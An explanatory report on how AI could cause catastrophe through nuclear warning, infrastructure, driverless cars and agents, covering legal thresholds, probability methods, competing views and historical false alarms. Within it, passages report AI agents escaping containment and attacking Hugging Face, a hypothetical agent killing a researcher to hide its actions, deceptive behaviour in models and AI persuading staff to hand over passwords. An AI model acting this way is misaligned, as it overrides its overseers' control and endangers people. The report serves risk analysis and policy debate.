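# How AI could cause a catastrophe through nuclear command, critical infrastructure, autonomous systems and faulty designs: the scenarios and the evidence

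## What counts as a catastrophe, and the ways an AI system could cause one

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software for work that used to take human judgement, such as recognising objects in a picture, forecasting electricity demand or answering questions in ordinary language. Armed forces, power companies, carmakers and software firms now use it, or are testing it, where a mistake can kill people. Much of the worry concerns language models, which are AI systems that learn from text, answer questions and give advice. They can also act once someone connects them to software tools. An agent is an AI system that uses such tools to work through a task in many steps, with little or no human input.

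Several scenarios of mass harm recur in the debate. A nuclear warning centre acts on a false alarm from an AI system. Autonomous weapons strike the wrong people. Attackers use AI to help black out a country, or the software that runs a power grid or waterworks causes it to fail without any attack. A whole fleet of driverless cars fails on the same day. A fault in a product that AI designed, or in a program that AI wrote, affects millions of users. None of these has happened on the scale that people fear, so the debate is about pathways. A pathway is a chain of events that leads from an AI system's output or action to large-scale harm, and each event in the chain can be checked.

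### How much harm makes a catastrophe

The everyday meaning of "catastrophe", harm far beyond an ordinary accident, is too vague for a law or a forecast. Legislators and researchers have instead defined it with numerical thresholds, which differ widely.

The lowest thresholds are set in law. California's SB 53 is a 2025 law on frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that take the most computing power to train. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). According to the California State Assembly analysis of the bill, the $1 billion must be property loss from a single incident.

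New York's RAISE Act originally set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damages, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's commentary. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its definition of catastrophic risk is now the same as California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York seems to have lowered the figure from 100 people to 50 to match California's text, not because of new evidence about the risk.

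Researchers mostly set a higher threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey of AI experts, practised forecasters and the public, used two: an event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and a global catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts about harms that cause more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democracy. The $100 billion figure also appears in GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, which suggests $10 billion as a more useful trigger for precautions.

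| Threshold | People | Money | Dollars per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York (amended) | more than 50 dead or seriously injured | more than $1 billion | $20 million |
| New York (original) | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | at least $1 billion | $10 million |
| Forecasting Research Institute, smaller event | at least 50 dead | $100 billion | $2 billion |
| Saeri and colleagues | more than 1 million dead | more than $100 billion | $100,000 |
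| GovAI | none | $100 billion | n/a |
| Forecasting Research Institute, global catastrophe | more than 10% of humanity, over 800 million | none | n/a |

The last column divides each definition's dollar threshold by its threshold for the number of people. The results vary by a factor of 20,000, which shows how poorly the definitions agree. An accident that killed 200 people and destroyed $2 billion of property would meet the legal threshold and the Forecasting Research Institute's smaller one, but fall far short of Saeri and colleagues' threshold. An attack that destroyed $30 billion of property and killed nobody would meet only the legal threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem within their own scale, where a lasting authoritarian takeover might belong beside 100 million deaths rather than one million. A probability of "catastrophe" therefore means little without its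 threshold, and different probabilities do not necessarily conflict if they rest on different thresholds.

The legal definition's numerical thresholds are low, but it also limits the conduct that counts. Under the amending bill printed by the New York State Senate (2026), the model must do one of three things: give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The bill excludes lawful activity of the federal government and applies only to general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations.

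On a plain reading, the bill's definition leaves out many of the scenarios above, however many people die in them. A driverless car's software is not normally a general-purpose model, and a driving error is not murder. A grid operator who follows a bad forecast has still supervised the system, even if poorly. Fifty-one deaths in fifty-one separate crashes are not a single incident, but the bill's text does not settle whether they would count as one if a single faulty update caused all the crashes in the same hour.

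### Four roles for the AI system

The pathways differ in what the AI system does, and so in what could stop them.

An AI system that controls a machine can cause harm by making a mistake. For example, a driverless car might wrongly predict that a lorry will give way, and drive into it. No person intervenes between the prediction and the crash, so safety depends on testing beforehand and on backup equipment that works when the prediction is wrong.

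An AI system can also cause harm by giving bad advice to a person who acts on it. CSIS's *AI for the Grid* describes tools that forecast electricity demand hours or days ahead so that operators can schedule reserve generation. If the forecast is too low and the operator trusts it, the reserves are missing when people need them. The operator could have overruled the forecast, and researchers can measure whether people in that position do so.

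A person could also use AI to carry out an attack. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AI is assisting cyberattacks* argues that AI models lower the skill needed for hacking, so more people are able to attack. The danger depends on how many people want to attack, what they could already do without AI, and how good the defences are. A failure rate doesn't help estimate this danger, because the AI system is working as its user wishes.

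Finally, an agent can take a harmful action that nobody ordered. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). The Center for AI Safety describes the attackers as rogue OpenAI agents. Containment and monitoring are the main safeguards here, since there is no hostile user to refuse or arrest.

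Some real cases fit more than one category. Saeri and colleagues had one category for people who deliberately use AI as a weapon and another for dangerous capabilities, which could cause harm through misuse, a system that pursues the wrong goals, or an accident. They acknowledge that the two overlap. If a criminal uses an agent to attack a bank and the agent then spreads to a hospital without being told to, the case involves both an attack and an unordered action. The distinction still matters when choosing remedies, because requiring human approval may help prevent an agent's unordered actions but won't stop an attacker who is willing to approve them.

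### How a single error grows

Most AI errors do no lasting damage because a person catches them or their effects stay local. Four terms describe why an error may or may not be caught or contained.

Keeping a human in the loop means that a system cannot take a given action until a person approves it. Armies, hospitals and utilities rely heavily on this arrangement. The approval is an effective safeguard only if the person has time to think, information that does not come from the same system, and the freedom to refuse.

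Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have raised doubt. People with this bias may follow bad advice, or miss a danger because the machine gave no warning. A person in the loop with this bias adds little protection, even though the safeguard still formally exists.

In a common-cause failure, many units fail at once because they share a fault, such as a bug in software they all run. Engineers often guard against breakdown by installing two controllers instead of one. If each fails on one day in a thousand, and the failures are independent, both fail on one day in a million. But if the failures come from a bug that a certain input triggers in a program both controllers run, they fail together on one day in a thousand.

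A cascade is a failure that spreads because each part that fails overloads or disables the next. When a power line goes out of service, its current shifts to the remaining lines, which may push one of them past its limit. In a common-cause failure, units that share a fault can all fail at once without being connected, so using different kinds of units helps. A cascade spreads through connections and takes time, even if only seconds, so operators may be able to cut off the failed part. The two can combine if a shared fault disables enough units to start a cascade among the rest.

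### What evidence can show about an event that has never happened

The evidence on these pathways comes from recorded events, experiments, simulations, calculations and expert judgement, in order from most to least direct. More direct evidence is not always more relevant, since a solid record of small accidents may cover only the early steps of a pathway to a large one.

A recorded event proves that its steps can happen despite real operators and safeguards. The attack on Hugging Face shows that agents can break into a company's computers without being ordered to, but not whether they could shut down a power station. Long historical records are also useful, within limits. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, an essay on past disasters, points out that none of the many technologies in history has caused a catastrophe in the sense it uses, so the arrival of one more cannot by itself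 raise the odds far above the historical rate. Anyone who expects worse from AI then has to name what is different about it. That seems a fair demand, and describing a pathway is one way to meet it.

Experiments vary one factor and hold the rest constant. For example, researchers can give one group of operators a faulty AI adviser and another group none, then count the mistakes in each. This gives a useful estimate of how often one step in a pathway to catastrophe would occur. But the participants know that nobody will die, and researchers cannot stage the last steps of a disaster.

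A simulation, such as a war game or a computer model of a power grid, can include those last steps and play out the whole disaster, sometimes by a route its designers had not thought of. But the outcome depends on the rules they wrote. If a language model orders a nuclear strike in a game, the result shows what that model produces from those prompts, but not how often a government would follow such advice.

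Calculation can estimate the size and limits of a harm. GovAI, for example, calculated how large a blackout would have to be to cause $100 billion of damage. This method can rule out a pathway whose damage would be too small to reach a threshold, but it cannot show that anyone will try that pathway, and an error in the inputs produces an error in the result.

Expert judgement can address questions that nothing else can, but it is the weakest of the five. Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings over several rounds and see one another's answers and reasons before they revise. This removes some misunderstandings, but Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their probabilities still "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". They add that small changes in the wording of the scale could push a risk above or below 10%, and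 that experts who gave the same number may have had different pathways in mind.

### Two tools for small probabilities

The probability that a whole chain of events occurs is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each taken on the condition that the earlier steps have already happened. For three steps:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

In the grid forecast example, suppose that in a given year there is a 10% chance of a badly wrong forecast, a 50% chance that the operator accepts it, a 10% chance that the reserves then fall short, and a 5% chance that the shortage spreads into a large blackout. Multiplying these invented numbers gives 0.00025, or a one in 4,000 chance of such a blackout that year.

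The probability of each step can depend on the steps before it. A heatwave, for example, might spoil the forecast and also use up the reserves. The chance of a shortfall given a bad forecast could then be 50% instead of 10%, which would raise the overall probability to one in 800. An analyst who multiplies the everyday probabilities of the steps as if they were independent will usually get too low an answer when the steps share a cause.

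The method is also biased by how finely a person divides the scenario. Ten steps at 50% each give about one in a thousand, so someone who keeps adding steps and cautiously gives each a moderate probability can make almost anything look improbable. A single chain also leaves out other ways to reach the same result. The total probability of a blackout is at least that of its most likely chain, and there may be chains that nobody has written down.

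The other tool puts an upper limit on the risk when nothing has gone wrong so far. If an event has a fixed probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n when p is small. This is the 95% upper bound, meaning that if the true rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no events in n trials would be below 5%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends the rule for samples above 30 and warns against reading "zero events" as proof of safety. It also advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly and for how long anyone looked for harm.

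Driverless cars are the standard example. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, researchers at RAND, an American research institute, calculated that such cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate, with 95% confidence, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. That distance is 3 divided by the rate, and a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than twelve years to cover it.

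Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a system safety mailing list, quotes Lorenzo Strigini as saying that this calculation holds only if the system, its surroundings and the way people use it all stay the same. A software update breaks that condition, at least in part. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* also defends the calculation, arguing that a safety claim which fails under ideal assumptions is certainly too optimistic. It adds that no developer starts from ignorance, so it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence engineers had before it began.

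For rare disasters, the bound is often too loose to be reassuring. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Treating those 81 years as independent trials, which is generous, gives an upper bound of about 3.7% a year. At that rate most people would live to see a nuclear war, but the record is also consistent with a rate close to zero. For a use of AI that is only three years old, the record is too short for the 3/n shortcut, and the exact formula gives an upper bound of 63% a year.

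## Four views of how serious these pathways are

The historical record fits almost any opinion about these pathways, so people judge them mainly by argument. Some expect disaster because armed forces and companies will trust AI systems that make mistakes. Others expect many failures, but small ones. A third group thinks AI will prevent more accidents than it causes, and a fourth thinks the main danger is a highly capable agent, whether it serves an attacker or acts on its own.

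People who hold these views do not agree on what counts as a catastrophe. Arms-control specialists usually mean a nuclear war, researchers at RAND have written about human extinction, and most of the others give no number of deaths. This section therefore uses the word in its everyday sense, except where someone's own threshold affects the argument.

### Error, speed and misplaced trust

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the Security Council in September 2025 that decisions on nuclear weapons "must rest with humans – not machines" (Mishra, 2025, *AI must not decide humanity’s fate, UN chief warns Security Council*). He also asked for a binding treaty by 2026 to ban lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control, and he listed cyberattacks on critical infrastructure among the ways people can use AI as a weapon.

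Arms-control specialists agree with the rule about nuclear decisions but think it too weak on its own. Daryl Kimball explains why in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026). The American, Chinese and Russian armed forces want AI to process more information in less time, both in conventional war and in nuclear command and control (the people, sensors, communications and procedures a state uses to detect an attack, decide on nuclear use and send the order). Faster operations leave commanders less time to think. Software may offer them a set of responses that omits more creative ones a person might have found. Leaders under stress are prone to automation bias, and AI output often sounds confident when it is wrong.

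A president in that position could satisfy the rule by personally approving a launch, even if the decision was based on a false warning and a short list of bad options. Kimball adds that states have not agreed on what human control means in practice, or on who is responsible for a breach. He wants command systems to have "firebreaks" that automatically block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear use. He also wants nuclear states to give up plans for prompt retaliation. This second proposal has little to do with AI, but it would give people more time to discover any mistake, whatever caused it.

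Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) argue in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025) that the danger may not require AI inside the nuclear forces. Escalation is a step by one side that raises the intensity of a conflict. It can be deliberate, accidental (the result of a mistaken or unauthorised act), or inadvertent, when a state crosses a rival's threshold without expecting to. Inadvertent escalation is a particular worry because conventional and nuclear forces share equipment. American early-warning satellites are used to detect both kinds of attack, and Russia's Iskander launchers can fire missiles with either kind of warhead. If one side uses AI to mount a sophisticated cyberattack on an early-warning satellite, the other may respond as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack.

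In that example the AI system does what its user wanted, but the two governments misread each other. Better software would not prevent that mistake and could increase the danger, because a state that believes its rival can find and destroy its nuclear weapons has a reason to use them early.

This seems a convincing account of how things could go wrong, but it doesn't show how often they would. Chernavskikh and Palayer themselves leave open whether military AI creates new risks, worsens old ones or changes the nature of escalation.

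### Failures that stay small

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are the best-known defenders of a calmer view. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they accept that AI will keep getting more capable but argue that this need not give AI systems the power to do catastrophic damage, because people choose what each system can access.

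Engineers have many ways to limit that power. A fail-safe puts a malfunctioning system into a safe state. A circuit breaker stops operations when a measurement passes a set limit. Under the principle of least privilege, a system gets access only to what its task needs. In a nuclear reactor, narrow automatic tools already handle the tasks that require superhuman speed, while people control the reactor as a whole. Narayanan and Kapoor have much less confidence in a human in the loop who approves every action. They expect that person to end up approving actions without checking them, or the arrangement to lose out to a cheaper, less safe one.

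They also expect organisations to extend trust gradually. Someone who tells a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible, and finds that it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips, will shut it down and redesign it. A system that interprets orders so literally would therefore never come to run anything important.

Competition could spoil this if companies cut corners to get ahead. Companies did so in steamboats, mining, meatpacking and early aviation, and Narayanan and Kapoor say they stopped once regulation made them pay for the harm they caused. Their modern example is driverless cars. Waymo, which they describe as cautious, leads on safety, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They also call Tesla aggressive, but acknowledge that nobody yet knows how its attitude to safety will affect the company.

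Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, between countries, civilian AI should be compared to nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons. States raced to build bombs but not unsafe reactors, because a careless country suffers most of the damage itself. This seems right for a driverless taxi or a hospital system, but less clearly so for software that many countries buy from the same few companies, where one firm's carelessness could do damage in all of them at once. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise a similar risk, that an agent controlling almost every consumer device could cause a catastrophic loss of data, and treat it as an argument against letting any company become so dominant.

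They also limit their argument by explicitly excluding military AI, on the ground that it involves classified capabilities and needs its own analysis. They therefore don't answer Kimball, and people who cite their essay as a reason to relax about nuclear weapons are misusing it.

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and geoengineering. RAND's researchers conclude that extinction is not a plausible outcome in any of the three cases unless somebody intends it, and that even then that actor would face significant constraints, according to a passage quoted by the technology news site The Sociable. Michael Vermeer, a senior scientist at RAND, considers pandemics a greater extinction threat than nuclear war, according to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*. But he calls both "real, tangible concerns" in Scientific American's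 *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, and considers them more so than AI doom.

Extinction is a high threshold, since a war that killed a billion people would leave more than seven billion alive. The RAND conclusion is therefore compatible with every nuclear scenario that Kimball fears, and it supports the calmer view only against people who predict human extinction.

Attacks are harder to fit into this view than accidents, because a criminal can use a new tool the same day, while companies may take years to adopt it safely. Narayanan and Kapoor concede this in a 2026 essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, and say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk. They were replying to the writer Derek Thompson, who argues that AI is abnormal because it develops dangerous abilities that its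 developers did not foresee, and that governments should therefore be able to stop companies from selling some models.

Their answer is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They think a ban on dangerous models would help for a few months at most, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones that companies keep to themselves. They point out that programmers have long had free tools that find security flaws far faster than an unaided person can. Attackers could use the same tools, but defenders gained more because they had deeper access to their own systems.

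They identify the weak point in their argument themselves. Resilience depends on legislators providing money and many agencies cooperating, and they describe the American federal government as bad at both. Their argument that institutions will keep harm small is less reassuring when they doubt one of the main institutions. Narayanan still sounded fairly confident in slides that the World Bank has published under the title *AI as Normal Technology*. He answered the question of how prepared people are for catastrophic risks with "We have work to do but we’re on track."

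A related position accepts that extreme risks are possible but gives them lower priority. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argues that researchers with limited resources should deal with more urgent harms from AI first. Someone could share these priorities and still think a catastrophe fairly likely.

### Fewer mistakes than people make

Dangerous systems already fail without AI, as when radar operators misread screens or drivers fall asleep. Optimists about AI therefore compare it with the people who do these jobs now rather than with a perfect machine.

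The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear danger, has collected the main arguments about nuclear warning. For *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 specialists, who did not reach a consensus. Many expected better sensors, and AI that combines their data, to make warnings earlier and more accurate. Leaders may have only minutes to decide whether to retaliate, and software that interprets the data in seconds would leave them more of that time to think. Kimball worries about this same gain in speed. Whether it helps depends on whether leaders use the saved time to deliberate or act sooner.

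Shaw and colleagues also describe a "multi-model rule", under which several distinct models vote on whether an attack is under way. Suppose each of three models raises a false alarm on one day in a hundred, and that their errors are independent. The chance that at least two of them do so on the same day is:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

The vote would cut false alarms from one day in a hundred to about three in ten thousand, but it would not protect against a common-cause failure, in which the models all err for the same reason. Nobody has ever seen a large nuclear attack, so developers would have to train the models on synthetic data, meaning artificial records of one. If all three models learned from the same flawed data, they might all misclassify the same flock of birds as an attack. One of the specialists warned that such data would need great care.

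AI might also give leaders more options. Shaw and colleagues suggest that language models could quickly work through an adversary's likely reactions and find compromises that no adviser had considered. Leo Keay develops the argument further in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, written for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. He argues that nuclear strategy is based on a few real crises and a limited number of war games, whereas AI could explore millions of possible crises and show where they tend to escalate. He wants people to keep making every nuclear decision, but thinks that refusing to use AI for analysis would itself be a risk.

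Kimball fears that AI will produce a narrow set of options, and Keay hopes for a much wider one. Either could be right, depending on how people build and use the tool. But a million crises simulated by one model are not independent evidence, because they all reflect what that model learned and the scenarios its user wrote. A mistaken assumption about how a Chinese leader thinks would affect all of them.

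Defenders already use AI in computer security. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face co-founder Clément Delangue told the UN Security Council, "we defended ourselves with AI", according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. The equivalent claim about driverless cars is that they should crash less often than human drivers because software does not drink, text or get tired.

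Even if all this is true, it concerns the average rate of error, and a catastrophe depends on the worst case. A driverless fleet might crash half as often as human drivers in a normal year and still be exposed to a common-cause failure, in which one fault affects many cars at once.

### A capable agent that looks for a way

Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. In January 2026 he published an essay warning that superhuman AI could do civilisation-level damage unless people intervene quickly and wisely, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). On 23 September he told the UN Security Council that AI was the top global security issue and proposed a ban on AI bioweapons, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*.

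Yoshua Bengio, a leading computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, also told the same meeting that the dangers were "real and imminent", The Indian Express reported. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that "we could lose control of the future to AI", according to Associated Press' *Tech Leaders to UN* (2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares present the bleakest version of this view in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

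Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that in four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, and that they made similar gains in other sciences. On this view, if this progress continues, an agent will eventually be able to plan and carry out an attack better than skilled people can.

Unlike a faulty machine, such an agent would search for ways to succeed. Suppose there are three ways to black out a city, and an attacker would succeed with them 30%, 25% and 20% of the time. A competent attacker picks the first. If engineers block it completely, the attacker moves to the second, and the chance of success falls only from 30% to 25%. The same repair would eliminate the danger of an accident that could happen only by the first route. The attacker may also find a fourth route that no engineer thought of.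 People who fear capable agents therefore think that even a careful list of scenarios understates the danger.

*The Hugging Face Incident*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the attack, illustrates the point with what it calls a "crazy scenario". It asks how far an agent would go to hide what it had done, and whether it would hack a Waymo to kill a passenger who was about to discover it, in this case a researcher. Nothing like this has happened. But a safety record of millions of miles would not show whether it could, because the car's driving software might be faultless until somebody else took control of the car.

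Much of the dispute with Narayanan and Kapoor is about alignment, the attempt to make an AI system act as its developer or user intends. They think that monitoring, limits on access and well-defended infrastructure can contain a system even when alignment fails. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* tries to refute six claims, including that control is enough without alignment and that advanced AI will be slow to spread.

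Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and more measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor put nuclear war in a different category, since more observation is unlikely to remove the uncertainty about it.

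This distinction is useful, but it doesn't justify waiting. Research on the asteroid could not make it more dangerous, whereas companies are building more capable AI while alignment research goes on. Gradual testing may not settle the question either, because a system might behave well in tests and badly once it has power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have already seen some deceptive behaviour in leading models. They regard it as an engineering problem, and one where defenders have an advantage because they can inspect the system from the inside.

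An AI agent could also get around technical controls by persuading people to help it. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that events have already proved some of these predictions wrong or soon will. If an agent could talk an employee into handing over a password, least privilege would protect a company less than its engineers assumed.

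The weakness of the capable-agent argument is that it is hard to test. A study of the listed routes cannot refute the claim that an agent will find a route nobody has listed. But the argument's defenders sometimes discuss specific scenarios and remedies, as Amodei did in his proposal to the Security Council about bioweapons. He also runs a company that builds the systems he warns about, which gives him unusual knowledge and a large stake in what governments do next.

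### How far the views are compatible

Much of the disagreement arises because the sources address different questions. The specialists whom Shaw and colleagues interviewed listed both better warning and new routes to nuclear war. Both are possible, since AI could remove most false alarms from a radar network and still leave a president with too few options. RAND's conclusion is also compatible with much of what Amodei and Bengio say. If extinction requires an actor that intends it and can overcome great obstacles, the question is whether an AI system could be that actor.

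The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), funded by the Future of Life Institute, instead sorts opinion into three camps: people who think AI is overhyped, people who think it is powerful but manageable, and people who think it may become autonomous and escape control. These camps differ over how capable AI will become, and people's views on capability only partly predict their views on danger. Someone who thinks AI is overhyped has good reason to keep it out of a nuclear warning centre, because they expect it to make mistakes there. Fear of capable agents, by contrast, depends on believing that AI is, or soon will be, very good at its work. As AI improves, there should be less reason to worry about simple errors and more reason to worry about agents.

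There is some agreement on remedies. Narayanan and Kapoor note that stronger infrastructure protects against both hostile people and misaligned systems, and nobody in the debate objects to strengthening it. Opinions differ on whether to restrict access to capable models. The Indian Express reported that Delangue told the Security Council Hugging Face had defended itself with a Chinese model because comparable American ones were more restricted. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's worry that safeguards can deprive defenders of useful tools. FAS recommends delaying broad access to abilities that mainly help attackers while strengthening the use of AI for defence, which is sensible if people can tell in advance which abilities those are.

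### The questions on which they part

**Does AI add errors or remove them?** The answer may differ by task, and finding it requires comparing AI with whatever people did before. The comparison is easiest under ordinary conditions, which are the least informative about disasters. Measuring accuracy would also miss some risks, since the satellite example involves no technical error.

The sources differ on whether people will catch the errors that remain. Keay relies on human judgement to do so, while Kimball doubts that it would stay sound in a crisis. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to monitor a system and call in a person only when something looks wrong. But Chernavskikh and Palayer warn that operators who rely on AI can lose their skills, so the person called in may be out of practice.

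How serious these pathways are depends greatly on whether harm spreads beyond the careless operator. If it doesn't, lawsuits and regulators can make other operators more careful after errors that do tolerable damage. This fails when the first serious error is already a catastrophe. Whether harm spreads depends on details of the infrastructure, such as whether operators can isolate a failed section of a grid and how many of them run the same software.

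**Are those able to attack also willing?** A government that could black out a rival's cities has to consider retaliation, and most criminals want money more than destruction. If few capable people want mass harm, cheaper hacking tools matter less than they seem. But an AI agent may not fear punishment, and it could do great damage without malice if the damage helped it finish a task. FAS therefore advises policymakers to ask whether a proposal treats people, people working with AI, or AI systems as the relevant actor.

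**Does anyone check the designs?** Narayanan and Kapoor point to aviation, where regulators have held AI to existing safety standards. They also point to formal verification, which programmers now use on AI-written code to prove mathematically that a program does what its specification says. But formal verification can't show that the specification is right, and not every product has a regulator like aviation's. A company in a hurry may also ask one AI system to check another's work, and both may miss the same errors.

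## Would AI in nuclear warning and advice make nuclear war more likely?

A president may have only minutes to respond to a false report of a missile attack, whereas grid operators may have hours to recover from a bad demand forecast, so it matters a great deal whether AI adds errors to nuclear warning or removes them. Catastrophe here means a nuclear exchange that kills more than a million people, the threshold Saeri and colleagues used. The United States and Russia each deploy more than 1,700 operational warheads, according to BusinessLive's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024), and a small fraction of either arsenal would pass that threshold if it fell on cities.

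### From sensor to launch

Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, describes nuclear use in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) as the end of a long process that depends on many connected systems. People often picture it instead as one choice by a head of state. In some situations leaders would have days or weeks to deliberate. The hard case is launch on warning, in which a state fires its missiles before the attacker's missiles arrive.

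Suppose Russia fires land-based missiles at American missile silos. The flight takes about 30 minutes. The other times below are also rough estimates, because governments keep the exact procedures secret.

Satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines within about a minute. Ground radars can confirm the attack only once the missiles rise above the radars' horizon. Meanwhile, officers at a warning centre take a few minutes to compare the sensors, check them for faults and report how confident they are that the attack is real. Duty officers then connect the president to senior commanders, who describe the attack and the possible responses. The president alone decides. To launch, the president gives an identifying code, and the Pentagon sends a short encrypted order to the crews. The crews check it against their own codes and turn their keys. Land-based missiles leave within minutes, and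 nobody can call them back.

Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. If detection and assessment take five minutes, assembling the conference takes five, the order and launch take five, and commanders want five in reserve, the president has ten minutes to decide. A missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive in less than 15 minutes, leaving almost no time. But the deadline also depends on policy. A president who is willing to lose the missile silos can wait to see whether anything explodes, because American submarines at sea would survive to retaliate.

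AI could enter this process at almost any point. More than 60 specialists discussed the possibilities at a meeting in February 2026, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises. They listed eight uses: weapons research, monitoring, advice on decisions, planning, communications, maintenance, management of the forces and direction of the forces. They thought research might carry less risk, while advice on decisions could carry an extreme one. For the steps that matter during an alarm, the position is roughly this:

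| Step | What AI might do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | combine data from many sensors and flag launches | reported in use |
| Assessment | judge whether the signals amount to an attack | reported in ordinary military intelligence, feared in the final judgement |
| Conference | summarise the situation and suggest responses | planned in general terms |
| Decision | choose the response in place of a leader | feared |
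| Order | route messages around damaged links | discussed |
| Launch | fire without a person's approval | feared |

Reports of AI in nuclear command systems call for some caution because accounts differ. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. Five months later, the specialists at the February meeting assumed that AI was already in parts of those systems. Kimball, writing for the Arms Control Association in September 2026, says the American, Chinese and Russian armed forces are racing to add it.

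Things may have changed in that year, but some of the disagreement is probably about where nuclear command and control ends. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command and control systems, according to Shanahan, and a huge number of ordinary military networks feed into them or could do so. People could disagree, for example, about whether software that sorts satellite pictures for a conventional war is part of the nuclear system. The US has described the aim of its plan to use AI for advice more clearly than the details. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", with humans keeping authority over it.

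### Four false alarms

Warning systems have produced serious false alarms without any help from modern AI. Four of them are especially well known.

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado and at the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighter aircraft took off, as did the president's flying command post, though the president was not on board. The attack was a simulation from a training tape that had got into the live warning system. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations, found that none had detected a missile, and ended the alert after about six minutes.

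On 3 June 1980, American warning screens showed two missiles coming from submarines, then about two hundred, then other numbers. Bomber crews started their engines. The communications equipment constantly sent test messages reporting zero missiles, and a faulty chip worth less than a dollar had begun replacing some of the zeros with twos. The changing totals made officers suspicious. Command posts also saw different numbers from one another, and the sensors showed no attack.

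On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. It had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for the heat of rocket engines. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had to decide what to tell his superiors at a time of great tension, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner. He reported a false alarm, though he said afterwards that he had not been certain. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. Ground radars later detected no missiles, but Petrov had to report before they could show that the alarm was false.

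On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators saw a rocket rise off the coast of Norway. It carried instruments to study the northern lights, but on radar it resembled a missile from an American submarine. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the operators. The alert went as far as President Boris Yeltsin, whose aides opened the case that lets a Russian president communicate with the nuclear forces. After several minutes, radar tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Specialists disagree about how close Russia came to launching nuclear weapons.

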